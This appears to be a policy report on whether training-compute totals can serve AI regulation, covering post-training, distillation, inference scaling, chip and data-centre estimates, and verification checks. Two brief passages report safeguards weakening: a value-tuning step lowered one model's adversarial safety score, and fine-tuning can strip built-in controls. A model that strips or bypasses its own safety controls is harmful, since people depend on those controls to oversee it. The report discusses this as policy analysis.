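The big developers have not published how their compute divides between pre-training and post-training, so the best evidence from 2026 comes from companies that build on other developers' open models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, wrote in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than for the previous version, on the same pre-trained model. Post-training used more compute than pre-training the base model.

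Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, building it on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the base model accounts for 15% of Composer 2.5's compute, and additional training and reinforcement learning account for the other 85%. The total is therefore nearly seven times the base model's, and someone who used a database's figure for Kimi K2.5 to estimate Composer 2.5's compute would underestimate it by that factor.

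The 85% includes both reinforcement learning and a further round of pre-training on code that came before it, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes. Cursor does not report the two separately or give a figure in operations, and it has a commercial reason to emphasise its own contribution.

Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 start from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% and Composer 2 scored 61.7%. On Cursor's own benchmark of harder coding tasks, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% and Composer 2 scored 52.2%. Extra compute explains only part of the difference, because Cursor also improved its training methods between the two versions.

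#### A complete account from a small developer

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, published a breakdown of training compute by stage, which is much rarer than a total. Their employer, the information company Thomson Reuters, took an open model with 397 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family and trained it further for legal, tax and news work. The researchers applied the Commission's hardware formula to each stage and added the results.

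| Stage | Chips | Days | Utilisation | Operations | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 11.8 | 85% | 2.5 × 10^23 | 54% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 64 | 0.7 | 66% | 5.4 × 10^21 | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning, short tasks | 208 | 2.7 | 35% | 3.8 × 10^22 | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning, long tasks | 224 | 5.7 | 56% | 1.4 × 10^23 | 31% |
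| Scoring answers during reinforcement learning | 32 | 8.4 | 35% and 56% | 2.6 × 10^22 | 6% |

Thomson Reuters' added training used 4.6 × 10^23 operations in total, and reinforcement learning with its scoring accounts for about 44% of that. The total leaves out all the compute Alibaba used to build the base model, without which the added training would have been useless.

The hardware method is also less reliable for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, because the utilisation figures vary more. The team measured utilisation on a smaller model and applied the results to the large one. The measurements varied by little more than one percentage point for continued pre-training, but by 16.5 points either side of 35% for the first stage of reinforcement learning. That is almost half the value, and well outside the 30% error that the Commission allows.

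The model's average score across many benchmarks rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, compared with 79.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Thomson Reuters chose the benchmarks and wrote some of them, and many test legal skills. The model's score on coding, which Thomson Reuters did not target, fell from 43.9% to 39.9%.

In an earlier step of the same project, the team adjusted the base model's values with 5.1 × 10^20 operations, about a thousandth of the later total, using only 210 chip-hours. The model's score for political neutrality rose from 51.5% to 85.3%, but its score on adversarial safety tests fell from 95.9% to 78.8%. Later training brought the safety score back to 93.4%. A regulator that tracked only operations would miss a change in behavior of this size, because the step that caused it adds too few operations to show in a rounded total.

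#### How the split affects what a model can do

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the balance between pretraining and post-training under controlled conditions. They trained small models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Chess suits this because a program can check every move and small models take little enough compute to train many times.

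Researchers trained models of four sizes for different lengths of time, applied reinforcement learning to each, and looked for the best result at every level of total compute. When total compute was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pre-training. As total compute grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters.

Pre-training remained important. Models with lower prediction error before reinforcement learning performed better after it, and models pre-trained on more games improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. A test with a one-billion-parameter model on mathematical text showed the same pattern. Because the two stages reinforce each other, these results support using total compute as a rough guide.

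The same total compute can produce different models, depending on how it is split between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made the chess models much better at solving a puzzle on the first attempt. For all but the smallest models, it hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, and more pre-training often raised that chance more. The best split therefore depends on whether a model will answer once or be run many times on the same problem.

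The reinforcement learning method also affects how much performance a given amount of compute produces. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that performance follows an S-shaped curve and that different methods level off at different levels of performance. A method that performs better with little compute can end up worse with more. It is unclear how far these results apply to the largest developers. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, argue that the main recent gains have come from increasing reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, describes the data on how reinforcement learning scales as thin, and expects that developers have made reinforcement learning much more efficient since o1 and its successor o3.

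### Distillation

In the classic form of distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single next token in ordinary text.

DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects other results. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary models with 60% less compute. Another model, distilled from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, used 50 times less. The paper puts the savings at up to about ten times and suggests that governments lower their thresholds by that factor for distilled models. Published savings range from 2.5 to 50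 times, mostly for small models, so any single correction would be rough.

Producing a student model takes compute to train the teacher, to generate the teacher outputs that the student copies, and to train the student itself. Epoch AI notes that policies typically count only the student's own training. But if a teacher has several students, adding its full training compute to each student's total would count the same operations several times.

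Meta's Llama 4 shows why the omission matters. Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly beat its competitors despite its size, but Meta used it as the teacher for the smaller Llama 4 models. A regulator might reasonably consider Behemoth a costly disappointment but still need to know about it to understand the smaller models.

Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding new, untrained parameters. Pistillo and Villalobos found that this takes 20% to 76% less compute than training a model of the larger size from scratch. The enlarged model's compute total is correct only if it includes the original model's training.

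### Synthetic data

Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. Epoch AI gives Microsoft's phi-4 as an example. Generating its synthetic data with GPT-4o, a stronger model, took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4. The share is presumably an estimate, since OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, and Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. It does not compare phi-4 with a version trained without the synthetic data, so the example does not show how much the data helped.

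The compute needed to generate training text depends on the model that generates it, not the model trained on it. If the generating model has ten times as many active parameters as the trained model, each token takes 20 operations per parameter of the trained model to generate (2 × 10) and six to train on. Generating a text once therefore takes more than three times as much compute as training on it once, and more still if the developer discards poor examples.

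Rules differ on whether a plain sum includes this work. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but according to Epoch AI, Biden's order did not. Even under a broad definition, it is not obvious which operations belong in a model's total. Moonshot used models to build whole practice environments, including the tools, tasks and marking criteria, for Kimi K2, an earlier version of Cursor's base model. Developers also use models to filter existing data or add worked steps to simple mathematics problems. All of these operations affect what the trained model learns.

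### Reward models

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer. A program can check a sum, but developers often use a second model to score something like a legal memo. Some train a reward model on examples of good and bad answers, which can require generating and assessing millions of responses.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their system's gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is the researchers' explanation, not the result of a controlled comparison. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for the verifier.

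Thomson Reuters provides a rare measurement of part of this compute. The 32 chips that scored answers performed about 13% of all the operations in its reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues included those operations in the total, which shows that a developer can count this work. But the judges were existing models, some of them open models from other developers, and the compute used to train them is not counted.

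### Tools added at deployment

A model that can search the web, run code or keep notes can do more than the same model on its own. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's o3 with and without tools and finds that the version with tools performs much better. It also cites Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's Claude access to tools and databases for programming.

A training compute total can't capture this gain, because the model and its training stay the same. For the same reason, the comparison holds even though Epoch AI describes the figure for o3's own compute as speculative. A developer can also release better tools months after filing its compute figure, and a customer can build them without the developer knowing.

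### Trading training compute for inference compute

Another way to get more from a finished model is to spend more compute on each question. The model can write a longer chain of working, or it can produce many answers from which a program or another model picks the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how much training compute this can replace:

- For most abilities, 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute gives about the same performance as 100 times the training compute. Beyond that, the gains usually level off.
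- For mathematics and coding, the exchange continues further. Between 100,000 and a million times the normal inference compute replaces 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute.

In their terms, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 operations per request. If its developer raised that to 10^14, the model would perform about as well as one trained with 10^26. They recommend that regulators add the equivalent training compute to a model's total. This model would then count as one trained with 10^26 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and equal to, but not above, the American one.

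The rates are approximate. They come from a 2023 Epoch AI study that Villalobos co-wrote, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that the experiments behind its estimates were not designed to measure such savings. The starting figure of 10^11 operations is also less natural than it looks. By the usual count of two operations per parameter, a model with 50 billion active parameters needs that many to write a single token, and about 5 × 10^13 to write an ordinary answer of 500 tokens.

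Pistillo and Villalobos raise two doubts about their own proposal. The first is that heavy inference may be too expensive to be worthwhile. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations instead of 10^26, then uses 1,000 times the usual compute, or 5 × 10^16 operations, on every 500-token answer. After about two billion answers, it has used up the compute it saved on training. A popular chatbot could reach that number in days or weeks, but a research team with a few thousand hard questions never would. Trading training compute for inference compute is therefore most attractive when a few good answers are very valuable.

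The second doubt is about enforcement. At the rates for mathematics and coding, a model trained with 10^22 or 10^23 operations could matter, and hundreds of models are above 10^23. Regulators would struggle to track how much inference compute each of them uses.

#### Later work on the exchange

Later research has treated the exchange rate between training and inference compute as dependent on the task. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analysed a simplified mathematical setting in which a model produces several candidate answers and a reward model selects one. Extra inference helped more than extra training when the task was easy enough and the reward model was good, but the advantage shrank as the task became harder. If that holds for real models, inference substitutes least well for training on the difficult tasks that worry governments most, though the setting is too simple to show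 whether it does.

Epoch AI reaches a compatible view in a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord. When a model can solve a task with more inference, adding inference compute often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning compute. But reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks that it could not do before with any amount of inference. Epoch AI adds that the price of reaching a given capability falls rapidly, so a model that is too expensive to run this year may soon be affordable.

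Developers may start to plan for heavy inference when they design a model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the usual scaling laws to cover inference as well as training. It counts training compute by the parameter method and adds 2 × N × k operations for inference, where N is the number of parameters and k the number of answers the model produces for each question. A smaller N reduces the compute needed for each answer, so the same compute budget allows more answers. Under the extended laws, the best models are consistently small and trained on much more data than standard practice recommends. Two models with identical training totals could therefore suit different uses, and a regulator would need the parameter count and the planned number of answers per question to tell them apart.

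A developer's total inference compute would not fill this gap, because capability depends on the compute used per question, which the user often chooses. A million answers at 5 × 10^16 operations each add up to the same total as a billion at 5 × 10^13.

#### Governing inference directly

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) points out that neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's order addresses inference. It repeats the claim that 10^24 training operations with heavy sampling can substitute for 10^26, but offers no new measurement of it. It concludes that training thresholds are still useful for initial screening but cannot govern what happens after training, and it reviews 20 mechanisms that could.

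Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, using evidence from four vendors, and judged that the technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five. The highest rating means only that the technology exists in some product, not that a regulator could rely on it. The ratings also don't cover models that people run on their own computers. No mechanism was adequate against a government with highly capable technical staff that ran the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model.

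Cloud companies that rent out training clusters also run models for customers, so they are a possible source of information about inference. But inference requests are small, numerous and often automated, so they are much harder to track than a few long training runs. Monitoring requests would also intrude on the privacy of the people who send them.

### Compute that never goes into a named model

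All of these comparisons start from a particular model, but developers also use a great deal of compute on work that no released model's total includes, such as experiments, failed ideas and unreleased models.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of AI companies' spending on research and development (R&D) compute goes to final training runs. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, including around $500 million on the final training runs of released models. Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their own spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, which allowed a comparison with OpenAI.

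| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending figures for the Chinese companies come from their stock market filings, but the cost of their final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu listed the models that each company had released, allowing a quarter's delay between spending and release. They took each model's training compute mostly from Epoch AI's database and converted it into chip-hours and then dollars.

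A training run of 10^24 operations on H800s at 25% utilisation takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. The same run costs $5.6 million at 15% utilisation and $3 an hour, and $1.2 million at 35% and $1.50. Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations across ranges like these to see how much the results could change. MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

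These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. If final runs take 10% of the money at 35% utilisation and everything else runs at 15%, final runs account for about 21% of the operations. Z.ai's figure may instead be too high, because its disclosed spending covers rented computing services but not all the hardware it owns.

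Under a rule that covers only named runs, a regulator sees most of a released model's direct training but only a small part of its developer's activity. If a 90-day run on 100,000 chips makes up a tenth of a company's R&D chip-hours for the year, the company would not have to report the other nine-tenths, which is equivalent to more than 220,000 chips running all year. A second company could file an identical notification and have almost nothing else under way.

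Much of the unreported compute is probably harmless, since many small experiments don't together produce a dangerous model. But some of it goes to work that leads to later models, such as testing new methods and training models for internal use only. A regulator can learn more about a company's next model from this work than from its most recent final training run, which is one reason some researchers have proposed that developers disclose compute by type of work.

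Denain and Wu also looked for signs of catch-up progress in these shares, since a company that copies proven ideas should need to spend less on experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's share, which is close to OpenAI's, doesn't fit. With three companies and wide margins of error, they consider the evidence inconclusive.

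### Whether the most capable models still cost the most

Despite these gaps, the writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind did not conclude that governments should stop using compute totals. They expected new capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the highest compute spending. Like Heim and Koessler, they thought a total could still identify which models deserve a closer look. Google has an interest in how governments regulate its models, but the article is mostly about the measure's weaknesses.

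Later evidence partly supports this reply. The chess experiments suggest that reinforcement learning helps most on a well-trained base, so a developer cannot simply replace one with the other. Cursor did very well with Moonshot's base model, but according to its *Composer 2.5*, the company is now training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Thomson Reuters spent under $450,000 on its final training run, but only because Alibaba had already paid for the base model.

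GPT-5 is the clearest counterexample to the idea that more training compute means a more capable model, since it overtook GPT-4.5 with what was very likely less compute. Thomson Reuters claims that the training it added was worth up to seven months of progress by the leading companies. That estimate may be generous, but a regulator has to consider developers who reach a capability a few months later with far less compute, as well as those who reach it first.

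Epoch AI warned that compute totals could stop identifying even the leading models if the operations that rules count contribute less and less to a model's capability. A regulator that wants a list of the ten or twenty largest developers can tolerate a total that is 30% too low, because the largest runs are usually far above the threshold, but not an error as large as the one for Composer 2.5, where counting only the base model's compute would give a total nearly seven times too small.

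## Outside estimates of chips, sites and energy

The value of a reporting duty depends on what a regulator could learn without one. Outside researchers can already estimate how much computing power the largest developers have, usually to within a factor of two, and can find many of the biggest data centres in satellite images. They know much less about individual training runs, because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute.

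### Why published compute figures became rare

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long research paper in 2020. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it left out the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to share more with third parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), documentation for OpenAI's later models is scattered across launch posts, web pages and system cards (documents about a model's testing and safeguards). OpenAI's reasons for withholding compute figures, like the trade-secret argument, apply less to confidential reports.

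Other companies have also become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they tell the public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The two averages are not strictly comparable, since the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies that scored badly, such as xAI with 14. But scores also fell for companies that appeared in both years. Meta dropped 29 points, OpenAI 14, and Amazon, Anthropic and Google between two and six.

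Several companies disclosed their training operations and hardware for the first time when invited to submit reports for the 2024 edition. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10^23 operations and energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. On H100s at 35% utilisation and peak power, that many operations would take about 660,000 kilowatt-hours, so the two figures are consistent, though AI21 may have calculated one from the other. It disclosed neither figure in 2025. Stanford (2025) lists AI21, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among ten companies that publish none of the key information on environmental impact, including energy use.

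Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee transparency, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For more than 40%, they found no sign of which company's chips had trained the model, even though they counted a mention of Nvidia's programming software as a sign. They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic have used chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon but don't disclose which chips trained which model.

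In 2024, the Commerce Department relied on Epoch AI's count of large models when it proposed its reporting rule. An equally reliable count would be harder to compile now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes data on the training compute of closed frontier models as limited after early 2025.

### Estimating a developer's chips

Outsiders can still estimate how many chips a developer has in total. Developers rarely publish the number, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) works mainly from electrical power, spending and chip purchases. OpenAI is the simplest case because it has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The calculation for 2025 has four steps:

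1. Allow for errors in the 1.9 gigawatts. OpenAI appears to round to the nearest 0.1, so the true figure could be about 50 megawatts higher or lower.
2. Decide what the figure measures. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that it is IT power, the power that the computing equipment can draw. If it also covers cooling and other building loads, the IT power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.
3. Work out which chips the power supplied. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay of six weeks to six months for installation.
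4. Divide the power by the amount each chip needs. With its share of the surrounding equipment, an H100 takes about 1,450 watts. A chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation takes about 2,090 watts but can do as much as 2.53 H100s.

The third step greatly affects the estimate. If all 1.9 gigawatts had powered H100s, OpenAI would have had about 1.3 million of them. If all of it had powered Blackwell chips, the total would have been about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

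Epoch AI combines the steps in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range and calculates the total. The median result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and 90% of the results fall between 1.25 and 2.19 million. This range depends on Epoch AI's judgement of what is plausible for each input. For example, Epoch AI prefers the IT power reading partly because the alternative gives a surprisingly low total.

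A second method, based on spending, supports the result. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at typical rental prices implies about 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimates are 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
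|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, and an estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, and an estimate of the lab's share |
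| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Statements about its own sites |

The Anthropic figure is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI considers it less certain than OpenAI's disclosure of its own capacity, because a company may be biased about a competitor. The figure also seems high given Anthropic's spending. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year, while the memo gives it about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. The mismatch may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. One Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, which supports a large total.

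Estimating how many chips Google's and Meta's AI labs use is difficult because both companies also use AI chips for other work, such as choosing advertisements and recommending content. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of Google's working chips at 32% to 67%, and describes its range for Meta's lab as "pretty rough".

The estimate for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest range of the five. SpaceXAI owns most of the chips it uses, and its parent company, SpaceX, described the main sites in the prospectus for its public share offering. This estimate therefore depends partly on a legal duty to inform investors, while the OpenAI estimate depends on figures that OpenAI volunteered and could stop publishing.

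#### Shares of the world's compute

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. From this, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's working AI compute and that the top five developers together probably had less than half. The middle estimates in the table add up to 38% if installation takes three months and 51% if it takes six.

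These totals show which companies can train a model above a compute threshold. At 35% utilisation, OpenAI's chips could have performed 10^26 operations in about two days if all of them had been used for one run. But the estimates combine research, training and inference, and they count all the chips available to a developer, including any that are idle. Nobody could use them to work out how many runs above 10^26 operations OpenAI carried out, or when.

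The estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI published its figures for the end of 2025 in May and September 2026, and OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its reported cloud bill for the whole of 2025.

### Finding and measuring data centres

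A cluster of 100,000 chips needs a large building, a lot of electricity and a way to remove heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers use these needs to find data centres and estimate their size. They start with news reports, company announcements and permit records, then look for the site on satellite images. Rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the area for newly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at another Amazon site.

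The cooling units also indicate how much power the computers can draw. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each unit from its type, size and number of fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the building implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

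Epoch AI then estimates the number of chips from the site's power, using what it knows about the chips the company was buying when the site opened. If the company has announced the number of chips, Epoch AI instead calculates the power from that number and uses the result to check the estimate based on cooling. Air quality permits provide another check, because data centres need them for their diesel generators and the permits often list each generator's capacity. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures of between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

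Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where Epoch could check its cooling model, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference figure. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted it to fit some of the same data. They have also made larger mistakes, such as misidentifying the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimating 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. The cooling model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

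By December 2026, the database covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that this is 46% of the world's AI compute, but the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Smaller sites are the hardest to find. A government could also buy a second estimate, since the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own data centre model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

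### What a site shows

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the four largest sites by power in November 2026. The last row, for a Huawei site in northern China, comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

| Site | Owner of the chips or site | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
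| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

With an error factor of 1.4, New Carlisle could have anywhere from about 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so it may not rank first by power. It ranks third by computing power because Amazon's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest ones. Estimating Horinger's computing power from its megawatts, on the assumption that it used the same chips as Colossus 2, would give a figure too high by a factor of about 2.5. A regulator that collects energy figures therefore also needs to know the type of chip.

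A site's location shows which government has authority over it. Most of the sites Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, but the fifth largest by power is in Johor, Malaysia. These public estimates include locations, while none of the California, New York, Illinois or EU rules requires a developer to report its training site.

Construction also gives early notice of growth. The largest sites take under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and satellite images show the ground being cleared. The 2024 federal proposal would have covered only companies' plans for the next six months. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that New Carlisle will reach 1,925 megawatts in 2028, and that Microsoft's Wisconsin site will be the largest that year, at 2,263 megawatts. Such projections can be wrong by a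 year or more. Microsoft paused the second phase of the Wisconsin site in January 2025.

Outside observers can infer little from a site's size about the models that developers train there. At 35% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in about three days, or in a month using a tenth of its chips. In the second case, the other chips could be answering customers' questions, and aerial images wouldn't show the difference. Meta, for instance, built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in 2024 and said it would train frontier models on it, but trained Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed run of 2025, on 32,000. Average power use at these data centres is typically 60–80% of capacity, so capacity also overstates consumption.

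### Owners and users of chips

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them because they rent almost all the chips they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that provides them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (a cloud company that specialises in AI), and Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google.

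A regulator that looked only at who owns AI chips would overlook two of the most important developers and overestimate how much computing capacity others have for their own work. Google owns more AI chips than any other company, but about half of its AI computing capacity goes to its cloud business. That business serves outside customers, including Anthropic, as well as businesses that use Google's own models.

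A site's user can also change while its owner and building stay the same. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older Memphis site, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. At Colossus 1 alone, the deal transferred the use of more than 220,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, a competing developer, to Anthropic. Google then agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October.

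Even careful records can mislead about who was using a site at a given time. Epoch AI's table of record-breaking sites lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, although xAI was using it then. The table appears to show the current user next to the historical date. A regulator would also need the rental dates to know who was responsible for a run on a given day.

It also isn't always clear who counts as a chip's user. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on its own chips, and counting those chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. Epoch AI leaves them out because OpenAI doesn't pay for or control them. It includes similar arrangements in Anthropic's total because Anthropic does pay.

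Epoch AI says that agreements about who uses a particular data centre are often secret. Biden's 2023 order would have required owners of large clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power, which outsiders can now often estimate. The tenant's identity would be more useful, and the cloud company has it in its contracts.

### Proposals for energy reporting

Some members of Congress want data centres to report more, mainly because of their effects on the environment and electricity bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, which Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced in June 2026. Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version a day later. A 2024 bill would have set up a voluntary reporting system without defining which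 data centres it covered.

The 2026 bill covers any facility, or connected group of facilities, that houses AI computing and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts. The operator would have to report the "full range of environmental impacts" to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. The agency would publish the reports, leaving out confidential business information. It could fine operators that were more than six months late, but the bill doesn't set the size of the fine or provide extra money for the work.

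The bill's sponsors chose the 50-megawatt threshold for environmental reasons, but it would also suit a safety regulator fairly well. If cooling and other building loads add a fifth to the computers' power use, 50 megawatts is enough for about 29,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in a little under four months. The bill would therefore cover most single sites in the United States that could train a frontier model, as the states define it, within three months. Newer chips do more per watt, so some sites below the threshold could also train one in that time.

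An official list of these sites would fill gaps in Epoch AI's database, especially among smaller data centres. If the reports included electricity use, as seems likely, they would also show how much of its capacity each site was using, which satellite images of cooling equipment can't. But an annual total wouldn't reveal a training run. At 70% of capacity, the computers at New Carlisle would use about 6,400 gigawatt-hours a year. A 90-day run on 100,000 H100s would use less than 5% of that, and the report might not arrive until months after the run ended.

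Another data centre bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, passed the House by 417 votes to 3 in September 2026 before Democrats blocked it in the Senate. It would direct state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need, but would give a safety regulator little information. The environmental bill's prospects should improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. Barragán sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two that received it.

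As described, the bill would require reports from data centre operators but not from their tenants. SpaceX would report on Colossus 1 for 2026 and might not have to mention that Anthropic had taken over the chips in May.

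## Checking what developers report

Governments that collect compute figures get them from the developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examined the EU AI Act, Biden's 2023 order and the UK's voluntary testing programme. It found that none had an independent technical way to check that a reported total is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every large run. The European Commission can ask for more documents, but the developer writes those too.

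The possible checks differ in how ready they are and in how much the checker must see. The same paper rates readiness on a four-point scale. A "currently deployable" check exists as a product or a working prototype, and a "near-term" one needs engineering but no fundamental research. A check that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only an idea. These ratings are informed judgements based on a review of published work, not test results. The table uses them where they exist.

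| Check | What the checker has to see | Readiness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside estimates of chips and sites | Nothing inside the company | In use | Partly tested against permits and company figures |
| Electricity readings for a site | Meter data | Deployable for a rough check | Judgement |
| Cloud providers' billing records | A customer's chip types and chip-hours | Deployable | Judgement |
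| Software that recognises AI training | Power, network and chip activity | Deployable if the operator cooperates | Tested, with cooperative operators only |
| Auditors reading workload logs | Users, code, datasets and some transcripts | Proposed in detail | Argument |
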